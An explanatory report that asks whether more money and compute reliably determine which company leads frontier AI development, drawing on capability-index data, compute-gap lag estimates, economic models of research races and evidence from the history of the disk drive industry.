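# Does Greater Capital Reliably Decide Who Leads Frontier AI Development?

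## What do "capital" and "leading" mean here, and how does one become the other?

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given date. A handful of companies build them by running very large numbers of specialised chips, and those companies differ widely in how much money and computing capacity ("compute") they have. Epoch AI (2026), a research group that tracks the industry, believes that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (the AI arm of SpaceX) had the most compute in 2025 and 2026. Several Chinese developers have about a tenth as much. Many people expect the richest developer to have the best models. Forecasts that the industry will shrink to a few firms rely on that expectation, as do safety plans in which a well-resourced developer stays ahead long enough to be careful. Whether the expectation is right depends partly on what "capital"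 and "leading" mean, since each word covers several things, and a developer can have some of them without the others.

### Four kinds of capital

Money raised is the loosest measure of capital. A developer with cash still has to find chips, and a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. The same sum also buys more compute over time, because chip performance per dollar has risen by about 49% a year since 2023.

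The amount of compute a company owns is a more concrete measure, but it can be very misleading. The usual unit is the H100-equivalent, the capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip. Epoch AI divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's, so a million of Google's TPUv7 chips count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The largest known AI data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has about 1.5 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* reports that SpaceX rents out some of its capacity to other companies, including Anthropic and Google. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent their compute, so a ranking by ownership would almost entirely miss two of the strongest developers.

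The compute a developer can use is a better measure than the compute its parent company owns. Google owns a huge amount of compute, but much of it isn't available to Google DeepMind because Google rents it to other firms or needs it for other products. But developers rarely disclose how much compute they use, so Epoch has to infer it from electricity capacity and spending. Epoch regards its figures for Google DeepMind and Meta as especially uncertain.

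The compute for one training run costs much less than a lab spends overall. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final runs that produced released models. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and basic research. A rival that already knew what to run could match the final runs for about a tenth of the total, which is one reason a low reported training cost is weak evidence of how much capital a model's developer needed.

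### Three ways of leading

In the plainest sense, leading means having the best public model today. Such a lead can be short. Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro took the top score on Epoch's capability index on 18 November 2025, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro passed it 23 days later.

Keeping a lead depends as much on the rate of improvement as on the current score. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread of notes begun in 2024, splits the index's frontier by developer. OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled in 2024, which put it in front for a long stretch. Anthropic's rate roughly doubled only in late 2025, from a slightly higher starting rate. Anthropic was then improving faster than OpenAI while still behind on score, and it caught up.

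Leading can also mean having the strongest unreleased model. Developers use their best systems internally before they sell them, and sometimes never sell them, so public scores can understate a lead or hide it. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd had to use outside estimates for Mythos, Anthropic's strongest model at the time, because Epoch had published no official score for it.

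In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's record of pretraining loss, a measure of how well a raw model predicts text, and proposed it as a metric for comparing developers. Kaplan (2026) replied with Anthropic's own curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Loss is an incomplete measure of who leads because, as Kaplan points out, it does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches a model to solve problems, write code and act as an assistant. A developer could therefore trail on loss and still have the more useful model. OpenAI also measures its loss on its own private code, so outsiders cannot test other models on the same data.

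Which sense of "leading" matters depends on who is asking. A customer cares about the best model on sale, while an investor cares whether the lead will last. For safety, unreleased models may matter most, since a dangerous capability would appear in them first.

### What "reliably" has to mean

Suppose the developer with the most usable compute has the best model in four years out of five. That developer is the best bet for any single year, but a plan that depends on the same developer leading for five years running is much less likely to succeed. If the years were independent, the chance would be 0.8 to the fifth power, or about one in three. The true figure would be higher, because a developer that leads one year is more likely to lead the next, but it would still be far too low to base a policy on.

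A strong tendency is a weaker claim than a rule one can plan on. A single case of a poor developer overtaking a rich one breaks the rule but not the tendency. The size of the gap also matters. "The richest developer leads" could be true nearly always when the richest has ten times the compute of the next, but only about half the time when it has ten per cent more.

### How the index works

Single benchmarks, the standard tests for AI models, wear out: once every good model scores near 100%, the test no longer separates them. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets around this by joining 41 benchmarks into one scale. The method comes from educational testing, where statisticians compare students who sat different exams. Epoch AI gives each model *m* a capability *C*, and each benchmark *b* a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*, and then assumes that

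expected score of *m* on *b* = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and the benchmark's slope determines how sharply the score changes around that point. WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but a model that goes from 140 to 150 on the index should climb from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. A steep benchmark is therefore good at separating models near its difficulty, but it barely separates models far above or below it.

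A statistical fit estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, using only benchmark scores. It doesn't use release dates, developers' names or training compute, so comparing ECI scores with compute isn't circular. A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to be included. Epoch sets the scale arbitrarily by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

Each score comes with a 90% credible interval, which has a 90% probability of containing the true value if the index's statistical model is right. These intervals are wide compared with the gaps between the top scores. In Epoch AI's data of 1 September 2026, Claude Fable 5 had the highest score at 162.5 (interval 159.3 to 165.8), and GPT-5.5 Pro had 161.7 (159.0 to 164.9). Fable 5 was probably the better model, but the scores are too close to be confident of that.

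A model's score also shifts slightly with each new model or test result, even if its own results have not changed, because all the scores are estimated jointly. An earlier Epoch AI snapshot had Gemini 3 Pro at 154.0 and GPT-5.2 at 152.0. By September 2026 they stood at 153.1 and 153.3, putting GPT-5.2 ahead.

The index has biases as well as noise. Some scores are reported by developers, who may favour flattering tests. To counter this, Epoch AI also uses its own evaluations and independent leaderboards. Developers can also tune models to the benchmarks. Some evidence suggests that makers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, do this more aggressively. If so, the index understates how far those models trail. Google DeepMind funded *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the method, and some DeepMind researchers co-wrote it, though Epoch runs the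 index independently.

Since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before answering), the top score on Epoch's index has risen by about 14 points a year, compared with about 6 for the earlier, non-reasoning models. At 14 points a year, a one-point gain takes roughly 26 days. Fable 5's lead over GPT-5.5 Pro equals about three weeks of progress, while the uncertainty on either score alone is close to three months in each direction. When Epoch launched the index, a 5-point gain went with roughly a doubling of the length of task that models could complete, as measured by the evaluation group METR.

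### From money to capability

Developers spend most of their money on compute. Epoch AI could break down the spending of three companies. Its figures for Anthropic come from press reports of the company's late-2025 projections, and those for the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI) come from the documents they filed to sell shares in January 2026. The shares below follow from the dollar figures Epoch published.

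| | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, Jan–Sept 2025 | Z.ai, Jan–June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total expenses | $9.7 billion | $314 million | $312 million |
| Research and development compute | 42% | 45% | 59% |
| Compute for serving customers | 28% | 12% | 3% |
| Staff | 30%, including all other costs | 15% | 23% |
| Everything else | (counted under staff) | 27% | 15% |

Compute takes 70% of spending at Anthropic, 57% at MiniMax and 62% at Z.ai. The Anthropic figures are the least certain, and Epoch AI calls its own estimates there somewhat speculative. The accompanying summary, Epoch AI's *In both China and the US, compute makes up more than 50%*, put expenses at two to three times revenue for all three companies, but the figures support this only for Anthropic, which had $4.5 billion in revenue. MiniMax spent about six times its revenue and Z.ai nearly twelve times.

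Experiments use most of the research compute, and a shortage probably hurts them first. A new training method that works on a small model may fail on a large one, and the only sure way to find out is to try it at scale. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) found that even MiniMax and Z.ai, which can borrow ideas from richer rivals, use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs. The compute used in final training runs for frontier language models has risen about fivefold a year since 2020, and the cost about 3.5-fold.

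People outside the industry tend to overlook data as a way to turn capital into a lead. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) took one published model recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained models on the different combinations, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Six years of better data cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12, while six years of better model designs cut it by a factor of 3.7. Their models were tiny compared with frontier models and went through pretraining only, so the exact ratio may not carry over. Money can buy good data. Surge AI, a company that sells it, had passed $1 billion in revenue by 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic each spend billions on data, including the practice environments in which models learn by trial and error.

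Developers use capital to hire the researchers who choose the experiments. Junior research scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at the Chinese developer DeepSeek, and Epoch estimates that the gap is still about twofold after adjusting for the cost of living. Staff cost much less than compute, however. At Z.ai, compute cost more than two and a half times the whole payroll.

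Serving customers uses chips that could otherwise run experiments, but it also brings in money. Anthropic's 2025 figures leave about $1.8 billion after paying for the compute that served its customers, less than half of what it needed for its $4.1 billion research compute. Investors had to supply the rest. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, up from $433 million in all of 2023.

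Capital does not turn into a lead instantly or smoothly. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests the mundane explanation that OpenAI failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and collected two years of research gains and unused compute at once. gw offers this as the default hypothesis, not a settled one. If it is right, one of the richest developers in the field went two years without turning some of its resources into better base models.

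### How long a lead does more compute buy?

A simple formula turns a gap in compute into a gap in time. It rests on effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms and data used with it. Suppose a leader reaches some level of capability today, and a follower has *g* times less compute. Each year the follower's compute grows by a factor *c*, and better methods cut the compute needed for that level by a factor *a*. After *L* years the follower's resources have improved, relative to the task, by (*c* × *a*) multiplied by itself *L* times. The follower arrives when that product equals *g*, so

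lag in years = ln(compute gap) / ln(yearly growth of effective compute)

where ln is the natural logarithm and the yearly growth of effective compute is *c* × *a*. The formula assumes that both developers have equally good algorithms and data at any given moment, and that their compute grows at the same rate.

If compute grows fourfold a year and efficiency improves threefold, effective compute grows twelvefold a year. Fourfold is Anthropic's recent rate of growth in compute spending, between OpenAI's threefold and the fivefold growth of frontier training runs. A 2.4-fold gap, about what separated OpenAI's compute budget from Anthropic's in 2025, equals ln 2.4 / ln 12 = 0.35 years of growth, or a little over four months. A tenfold gap equals 0.93 years, or about eleven months.

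The threefold figure is old, though. It comes from Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models*, which found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months. That work covered only pretraining, so it left out gains from reasoning and other later stages of training. In February 2026, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* put the rate at around tenfold a year across all stages of training, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. Its writer acknowledged that the evidence is poor and that the number might be different on another day. A more recent paper, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), uses 3.2-fold, but derives it from the falling price of running open-weight models. The formula concerns the cost of training models, so the tenfold estimate fits better.

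| Efficiency gain per year | Growth of effective compute | Lag from a 2.4-fold gap | Lag from a tenfold gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× (low end of Epoch's range) | 8× | 5.1 months | 13.3 months |
| 3× (older estimate) | 12× | 4.2 months | 11.1 months |
| 10× (newer estimate) | 40× | 2.8 months | 7.5 months |
| 50× (high end of Epoch's range) | 200× | 2.0 months | 5.2 months |

With the newer estimate, the lags fall to about three months and seven and a half months. Faster progress in methods shortens the lead that a given amount of money can buy, because the follower can afford to match the earlier frontier sooner. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* measured how fast the cheapest way to reach an already achieved capability level improves, which is close to what a follower experiences. Its sixtyfold rate would cut the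 lag from a tenfold gap to five months.

At 14 ECI points a year, a 2.4-fold compute advantage amounts to only three to five points, about the size of the error bar on a single model's score. New record scores came every seven or eight weeks on average between September 2024 and June 2026, so a developer with that advantage could easily lose the top spot because of release timing alone. A tenfold advantage amounts to nine to thirteen points, which makes losing the lead that way much less likely.

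The formula's weak point is its assumption that both developers have equally good algorithms, which can fail in either direction. If the follower's methods are *k* times more efficient, the gap in the formula shrinks from *g* to *g*/*k*, so a follower 2.4 times as efficient would erase a 2.4-fold deficit. But some methods give a larger benefit to developers with more compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The Transformer needed 6.3 times less compute in training runs of 10^15 arithmetic operations, and 26 times less in runs thirty times larger. Two developers using identical methods would then benefit unequally, and the one with less compute would trail for longer than the formula implies. The experiments stopped far below frontier scale, so it is unknown how much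 of this effect remains there.

A follower's lag can grow slowly even when the leader's compute grows faster. If a follower started with a tenth of the leader's compute, and its compute tripled in a year while the leader's quadrupled, the gap would widen from tenfold to about thirteenfold. At the newer efficiency rate, the follower's lag would lengthen only from 7.5 months to 8.4.

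## What do economic models of research races predict?

The lag formula takes each developer's compute as given. But firms consider their rivals when they decide how much to spend on research. A rich firm may spend less than it could because a new product would reduce sales of its old one, or it may spend heavily on a product it barely needs to keep a rival out. Economists have modelled these choices since the 1960s.

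Two things limit how directly the models apply to AI. First, most of them describe patent races, in which the first firm to succeed takes the whole prize. They overstate the reward for being first in frontier AI, where a developer that comes second still has a model to sell. Second, they compare incumbents, which already sell a product in the market, with entrants, which don't. The incumbent is usually richer, but its wealth plays no part in the older models, which assume that any firm can raise the money for worthwhile research. The firms differ instead in how much each gains by winning. The assumption about funding has some support in AI, where investors paid for more than half of Anthropic's research compute in 2025.

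### Cannibalisation: the monopolist gains less

Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, asked whether a monopolist or a competitive industry has more reason to invent. Suppose a monopolist's current product will earn it 60 over its lifetime, in today's money, and a better product that replaces it would earn 100. The monopolist gains only 40 by inventing the better product, because it loses the 60 from the old one. An entrant with no old product gains the full 100. If the research costs 70, the entrant will pay for it and the monopolist won't, however much cash the monopolist has. Economists call the monopolist's weaker incentive the replacement effect, and the loss of its old profit cannibalisation.

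Arrow made the argument for inventions that make a product cheaper to produce. The monopolist's disadvantage grows with the size of the invention until the invention is "drastic", meaning so good that its owner can charge the full monopoly price without worrying about competition from the old technology. The gap between the two incentives then equals the entire old monopoly profit, 60 in the example. The gap is narrower for a small improvement, but the monopolist always gains less.

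Arrow's argument assumes, as he stated, that only the monopolist can invent, so it keeps its existing profit if it does nothing. He regarded a firm with a temporary monopoly, which others could break with their own innovations, as closer to a competitor than a monopolist. Every frontier AI developer is at best a temporary leader in that sense. The replacement effect could still weaken its incentive to invent, but it would also have to consider what happens if a rival invents first.

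### Preemption: the incumbent pays to keep a rival out

Richard Gilbert and David Newbery modeled that worry in 1982. Vickers's Oxford doctoral thesis, *Patent Races and Market Structure* (1985), presents their argument as an auction for a patent. If the incumbent wins, it keeps its monopoly and earns 100. If the entrant wins, the two firms compete and earn 40 each, a total of only 80 because competition lowers prices.

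The incumbent loses 60 if the entrant gets in, so it will bid up to 60 for the patent. The entrant gains 40, so it will bid up to 40. The incumbent wins by bidding just over 40, and it ends up with nearly 60 instead of the 40 it would have earned as one of two firms. The same result holds whenever a monopoly earns more than two competitors do together. If the incumbent's existing technology is as good, it may buy the patent only to stop anyone else from having it and never use it.

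The incumbent's advantage disappears when the innovation is drastic. The loser then earns nothing and the winner earns 100, so both firms will pay up to 100 to win. The incumbent outbids the entrant only when the two would share the market if the entrant won.

The auction is a generous way to model research because only the winner pays, whereas a real firm that loses a race has still spent its money. Vickers shows that when both firms lose what they spend, the outcome depends on who commits first. An incumbent that moves first has to spend 40 to deter the entrant. An incumbent that moves second hardly has to spend anything, because the entrant knows it would be outbid and stays away. If both commit at once, no pair of bids is stable. The firm about to lose would do better to spend nothing, the winner could then cut its spending to almost nothing, and the loser would re-enter. The usual solution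 is for each firm to pick its spending at random from a range, so the incumbent can lose. Gilbert and Newbery themselves later built an example with simultaneous moves in which the entrant was more likely to win.

Vickers also shows that preemption can fail when there are several ways into the market, because the incumbent has to block all of them. If two separate patents would each let the entrant in, the incumbent has to pay 40 for each, or 80 in total, to protect 60 of profit, so it gives up. Having several incumbents also weakens preemption. They all benefit when one of them blocks an entrant, so each would rather another firm paid.

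Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive Patenting and the Persistence of Monopoly"*, challenged another assumption, that the winner keeps the patent. Suppose the patent is worth 60 to the incumbent and 40 to the entrant, but the incumbent is worse at research and must spend 10 more to get the same result. The incumbent still wins the auction, since 60 minus 10 is more than 40. But if the entrant could win the patent and sell it to the incumbent for 50, winning would be worth 50 to each, because the entrant would collect that amount and the incumbent would avoid paying it. The incumbent would no longer have an extra incentive to win, so the better researcher would win. Gilbert and Newbery replied that an incumbent able to buy the patent could also buy the entrant's research resources in advance. Vickers mostly sided with them, arguing that competition authorities would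 probably block a patent sale that restored a monopoly.

### Uncertainty: the incumbent slows down

In the auction, the firm that spends more wins for certain. Jennifer Reinganum's *Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly* (1983) removed that certainty and got the opposite result for drastic innovations. In this model spending buys a rate of success. A firm with a rate of 0.5 a year will succeed after two years on average if nobody beats it to the invention. Call the incumbent's rate *x* and the entrant's *y*. In Vickers's presentation, the race is worth

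incumbent: (*m* + *xV* − *c*(*x*)) / (*x* + *y* + *d*)

entrant: (*yV* − *c*(*y*)) / (*x* + *y* + *d*)

where *V* is the value of the new product, *c* is the yearly cost of research at a given rate, *d* is the discount rate and *m* is the yearly profit on the old product. The top of each fraction is what the firm expects to receive per year while the race lasts. The bottom accounts for discounting and for the race ending when either firm succeeds.

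The firms differ only in *m*, the profit the incumbent earns each year until someone innovates. If the incumbent does slightly less research, it lowers its chance of winning but collects that profit for longer. The entrant has no existing profit to prolong, so in equilibrium it does more research than the incumbent and wins more than half the time.

The size of the effect depends on how long the race takes. In the earlier example, the new product is worth 100 and the old one is worth 60, or 6 a year at a 10% discount rate. If research at rate *x* costs 100*x*² a year, the incumbent chooses a rate of 0.32 and the entrant 0.35. One of them succeeds after about a year and a half on average, and the entrant wins 52% of the time. If research is five times as expensive, the average wait grows to about seven years, the incumbent spends about half as much as the entrant, and the entrant wins 58%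 of the time. In a fast race, the incumbent can protect little of its old profit by waiting, so its incentive to delay should matter less in an industry that replaces its products every few months than in one that replaces them every decade.

When an innovation leaves the old product some value, the incumbent also has a motive to innovate before an entrant does, which pushes it to spend more. Reinganum showed that the entrant still does more research if the innovation leaves the old product little enough value. Igami (2013, *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma*) later measured this preemption motive against the incumbent's reluctance to replace its own product, using data on makers of hard disk drives.

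Uncertainty alone doesn't put the incumbent at a disadvantage. In *Entry*, a set of lecture notes on game theory, Rasmusen (1999) models a race with an uncertain winner in which each firm pays for its research once and the old product earns nothing extra during the race. The incumbent and the entrant spend the same amount on a large innovation. On a small one, where the new product isn't worth the cost of launching it, the incumbent spends more and, if it wins, leaves the patent unused. Reinganum's result requires both an uncertain date of success and the incumbent to keep earning its old profit until then.

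### Leapfrogging: when the follower gives up

In the models so far, each firm makes one decision, but in a real race firms can watch each other and change course. In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues (1983) asked when the firm behind would give up.

One model starts with a race that is profitable for a single firm but loses money for both if neither drops out. Experience raises a firm's chance of success, and the firms can't speed up, so whoever starts first always has more experience. Suppose one firm starts a month ahead. At some point it will have enough experience that continuing is profitable even if its rival never quits. The rival, a month behind, would still lose money by continuing at that point and would have to drop out. Because the rival can foresee this, it has no reason to spend anything in the meantime and drops out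 on the first day. A head start of any length has this effect, even if the follower's chance of making the discovery first, had it stayed, would be almost as good as the leader's.

The result changes when the follower can leapfrog, meaning that it can get into a better position than the leader rather than just hope for a lucky win. Fudenberg and colleagues showed this by splitting the research into two stages. A firm that completes the first stage early can jump ahead of a rival with more experience and may push that rival out, so the follower may well stay in the race. The follower may have only a limited time to push the leader out, though, because after a certain date the leader can have enough experience to carry on even if the follower completes the first stage before it does.

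A follower can also leapfrog if the leader can't see what it is doing. For example, two firms compete for a prize of 100, and each needs a fixed number of steps to win. In each period a firm can take no steps, one step at a cost of 8, or two steps at a cost of 20, and it finds out what its rival did only afterwards. The leader needs one more step and the follower needs two. If the leader takes one step, the follower can tie by taking two, which gives it an even chance of the prize. If the leader takes two, the follower can't win. Either firm could exploit a predictable rival, so both randomize. The leader takes two steps 60% of the time, and the follower gives up 76% of the time. The follower wins about 5% of such races, and on average it makes no profit from trying.

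If the follower is two or more steps behind, it drops out, and the leader slows to the less expensive pace because nobody is chasing it. A bigger prize makes level firms compete hard for longer and makes a follower one step behind more willing to compete, but it doesn't bring back a follower two steps behind. Followers do worse when the leader learns of their progress sooner. If the delay halves, so does the largest gap at which the follower keeps racing, and as the delay shrinks towards zero, any head start is again enough to win. Frontier AI developers keep their best models private for a while, so the version with a delay probably describes them better.

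Harris and Vickers (1985), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, studied a race without uncertainty and found that the winner often behaves as if it had no rival. Which firm wins depends on how far each is from the finish, how much it values the prize, how patient it is and how efficiently it makes progress. A firm further from the finish can be the effective leader if it values the prize more or does better research.

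Harris and Vickers (1987), in *Racing with Uncertainty*, combined uncertainty with a race that unfolds step by step. In their main model the leader works harder than the follower, and both work harder as the gap closes. Vickers's thesis solves a race of this kind with three stages, in which each firm chooses its effort at every point and the cost of effort rises with its square. For a prize worth 1, the efforts and the leader's resulting chances are:

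| Stages left (leader, follower) | Leader's effort | Follower's effort | Leader's chance of winning | Chance if both always worked equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 3 | 0.31 | 0.19 | 77% | 69% |
| 1, 2 | 0.38 | 0.25 | 80% | 75% |
| 1, 3 | 0.17 | 0.07 | 94% | 88% |

Most of the leader's advantage comes from having less left to do. The difference in effort adds a modest five to nine percentage points. Followers don't give up completely in this model, because luck can always bring them back. *Racing Under Uncertainty*, a later version that allows one player to be stronger than the other, has a similar discouragement effect in some of the exactly solvable cases.

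*Racing with Uncertainty: A Patent Race Experiment* (Zizzo, 2002) tested the 1987 theory in a laboratory and found only limited support for it. Leaders did not invest more than followers, except perhaps those far behind, and the race did not turn into a monopoly as the gap grew. Tied players did invest more near the end, as the theory predicts, but players tended to invest more as they progressed anyway. The idea that a competitor invests less once it falls slightly behind therefore rests mostly on theory.

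### Contests: how strongly spending pays

None of these models gives one firm a bigger budget than another. A contest function does. In the standard version, which economists associate with Gordon Tullock, firm *i* wins with probability

*p*ᵢ = *x*ᵢ^*r* / Σ *x*ⱼ^*r*

where *x*ᵢ is the firm's spending, the sum runs over all the contestants, and *r* is how strongly spending pays. Doubling a firm's spending multiplies its odds against any one rival by 2^*r*. At *r* = 0 money makes no difference, and at *r* = 1 a firm's chance equals its share of total spending. As *r* grows, the biggest spender's chance approaches certainty, which brings back the auction.

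A developer with twice the budget of each of four rivals would win 2/(2 + 4), or 33%, of contests at *r* = 1 and 4/(4 + 4), or 50%, at *r* = 2.

| *r* | Wins with twice each rival's budget | Wins with ten times each rival's budget |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 26% | 44% |
| 1 | 33% | 71% |
| 2 | 50% | 96% |
| 4 | 80% | over 99% |

With twice the budget, the richest developer is the most likely leader at any *r* above zero, but it needs *r* = 4 to lead four years out of five. With ten times the budget, *r* = 2 is more than enough for that.

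Diminishing returns to research lower *r*. In Vickers's three-stage race, a firm's chance of completing the next stage equals its share of total effort, so *r* is 1 if *x* measures effort. But doubling effort quadruples its cost, so *r* is 0.5 if *x* measures money.

The stronger developer is more likely to win a race made of many small advances than a race to a single advance, because luck averages out. If one developer is twice as likely as the other to make each advance first, it wins a race to one advance 67% of the time, a race to three advances 79% of the time and a race to five 86% of the time. Money should therefore matter more when a lead comes from many small improvements than when it comes from one big idea.

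The contest function takes budgets as fixed, so it can't show a rich firm holding back to protect an old product. It also treats each contest as separate, so it leaves out leads that carry over and followers that learn from the leader.

Each model's answer depends on a different assumption. In Gilbert and Newbery's model, the incumbent wins because the higher bidder is certain to win. Arrow's monopolist and Reinganum's incumbent have less incentive to invest in innovation because it would cannibalise their existing profits. In the multi-stage races, a small lead decides the winner unless the follower can leapfrog the leader. In the contest function, the outcome depends on the size of the budget gap and on *r*.

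## Did better-resourced firms win past technology races?

Economists have tested these models most thoroughly on hard disk drives. The industry went through five product generations in about two decades, and the trade publication *DISK/TREND Reports* listed its manufacturers every year, including those that later failed. Records of research budgets are much rarer, in this industry and others, so most of the evidence compares incumbents with entrants, or large firms with small ones. Incumbency and size are imperfect stand-ins for money.

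### Disk drives: incumbents moved late

Each generation of hard disk drives used a smaller disk, from 14 inches across down to 2.5. To make the next size, a firm had to find a new arrangement of parts by trial and error and then build new assembly lines. Across the four changes of generation, Igami found that only about half of the incumbents ever made the next size. Those that did so were about two years behind the entrants. The rest gradually disappeared as demand for their old drives shrank.

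To find out why, Igami studied the shift from 5.25-inch to 3.5-inch drives between 1981 and 1998. Both sizes went into desktop computers, so they competed directly. Igami first used prices and sales to estimate how readily buyers switched between the two, and so how far a new drive would eat into sales of the old one. Igami then estimated what each drive cost to make, and so how much profit a firm could expect against a given number of rivals. Finally, Igami estimated the one-off cost of moving to the new generation, separately for incumbents and entrants, by finding the values that best explained when firms moved, stayed put or left the industry.

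The estimated cost of innovating was 1.99 for an incumbent and 4.60 for an entrant, in the same units, so incumbents had a large overall advantage. But the entrant's figure includes the cost of entering the industry, and an entrant could recover 4.00 of it by selling the business. That leaves 0.60 for the innovation itself, less than a third of the incumbent's cost. Igami concludes that entrants may have been better at innovating even though incumbents could do it more cheaply overall. The method gave no usable margins of error, so the precision of these estimates is unclear.

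Igami then reran the model with one incentive changed at a time. The measure was the gap between the share of entrants and the share of incumbents that had adopted the new drives, averaged over the first half of the period. The 2013 draft of the study gives these results:

| Version of the model | Gap between entrants and incumbents |
|---|---|
| Incentives as estimated | 10.3 percentage points |
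| Incumbents ignore cannibalisation | 5.3 |
| Firms ignore their effect on rivals (no preemption) | 16.5 |
| Incumbents and entrants face the same cost | 51.7 |

For the second row, Igami split each incumbent into two independent firms, one that kept selling old drives and another that was free to launch new ones. This roughly halved the gap. In the version published in 2017, Igami attributes at least 57% of the gap to cannibalisation.

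Incumbents also had a strong motive to keep rivals out, and without it they would have adopted the smaller drives even more slowly. Their adoption rate rose to a peak of 37% a year in 1988, just before demand for those drives took off, and then fell to 1%. By then a dozen firms already made the drives, so it was no longer worthwhile for another to start, and most incumbents that hadn't yet adopted them gave up.

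Entrants won the race to 3.5-inch drives, but the incumbents that followed were more likely to survive. At the peak, seven incumbents and ten entrants made the drives. By 1998, four of the incumbents and three of the entrants were left.

### Trailing firms innovated more, and large firms kept up

Between changes in disk size, drive manufacturers competed to fit more data on each square inch. Density rose about 30% a year until 1991 and about 60% a year from 1992 to 1997. In *An Empirical Exploration of a Technology Race*, Lerner (1997) found that firms trailing the leader innovated more, as Reinganum's model predicts. Lerner controlled for financing constraints, so the pattern probably doesn't just reflect which firms could raise money. It was weaker among firms that made drives for their own computers and when there were many entrants. Lerner suggests that these firms have less reason to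 react to any one rival.

The same pattern holds over the industry's whole history. The leader in density one year was less likely to innovate the next year than the firms just behind it. But firms far behind survived longer than they would have in a winner-take-all race. Each firm's density grew roughly as if by a random percentage of its current level, which favours the leader on average but lets luck overturn a small lead. Suppose two firms improve at the same average rate, the leader is 20% ahead, and luck shifts each firm's density by around 15% a year. The follower would be ahead about one time in five after one year, and about one time in three after four years.

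Large firms were good at this incremental race. In 1985, 79% of large manufacturers offered medium- or high-capacity drives, compared with 46% of small ones. In 1990, the figures were 82% and 41%. But firms that had faced many domestic rivals while small became less likely to leave the market and put more pressure on their competitors, while firms that faced the same competition while large showed no such improvement. A plausible reason is that a large firm's reserves, loyal customers and reputation let it survive weaknesses that would force a small firm to improve or close. The industry shrank from 86 manufacturers in 1985 to 20 in 1998, and small firms that came through enough competition became less likely to fail than large ones.

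The leaders' slowness had little to do with a lack of research or skill. Christensen's *The Rigid Disk Drive Industry* describes leading firms that spent aggressively on new components for their biggest customers but ignored newer markets, where entrants were selling smaller drives. Those drives improved quickly, and the entrants eventually took the established markets too. Christensen found no significant difference in how much performance entrants' and established firms' engineers got out of the same components. The analysis of who launched each new size leaves out companies such as IBM that built drives into their own computers, because the needs of the computer business decided when they changed size. The evidence that most favours entrants therefore omits some of the industry's richest firms.

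Firms that missed a new generation of technology could sometimes use their money to recover. Seagate had built its business on 5.25-inch drives, and by 1988 its revenue was stagnating as 3.5-inch drives took over desktop computers. In 1989 it bought the disk drive operations of the computer maker Control Data, which had advanced component technology. Most industry observers credited the purchase with saving the company, and it gave Seagate a strong position in drives for engineering workstations. But by 1993 Seagate was a weak third in drives for personal computers, its original market, behind the two firms that had pioneered the 3.5-inch drive.

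These findings fit together if established firms are strong within a generation of technology but weak when a new one begins. *Strategic Innovation and Technology Adoption in an Evolving Industry* presents a racing model of this pattern and tests it on drive makers from 1977 to 1997. Small firms sell their own products when they pioneer a generation or improve a young one. In a mature generation, they license their improvements to others, and the leaders tend to keep their lead.

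### Other industries: incumbents do better than their reputation

Disk drives are an unusually turbulent industry. In *The Incumbent's Curse?*, Chandy and Tellis (2000) asked whether incumbents fail as often in other industries. They started with 93 significant innovations since 1850 in consumer durables and office products, and found reliable information on 64. Three experts rated how new each innovation's technology was and how much it helped customers, and 53 scored high enough on both to count as radical. The study defines large firms as those with more than 2,500 employees.

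| Share of radical innovations introduced by | Before the Second World War | After it | Whole period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbents | 27% | 74% | 47% |
| Large firms | 17% | 74% | 42% |

Large firms never made up more than a quarter of one per cent of American manufacturers, so even 42% is far above their share of firms. The post-war figures are striking but rest on few cases. The percentages imply about 23 innovations, 17 of them from incumbents, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 54% to 87%. The study also counts only who sold each product first, so it doesn't show who made money from it.

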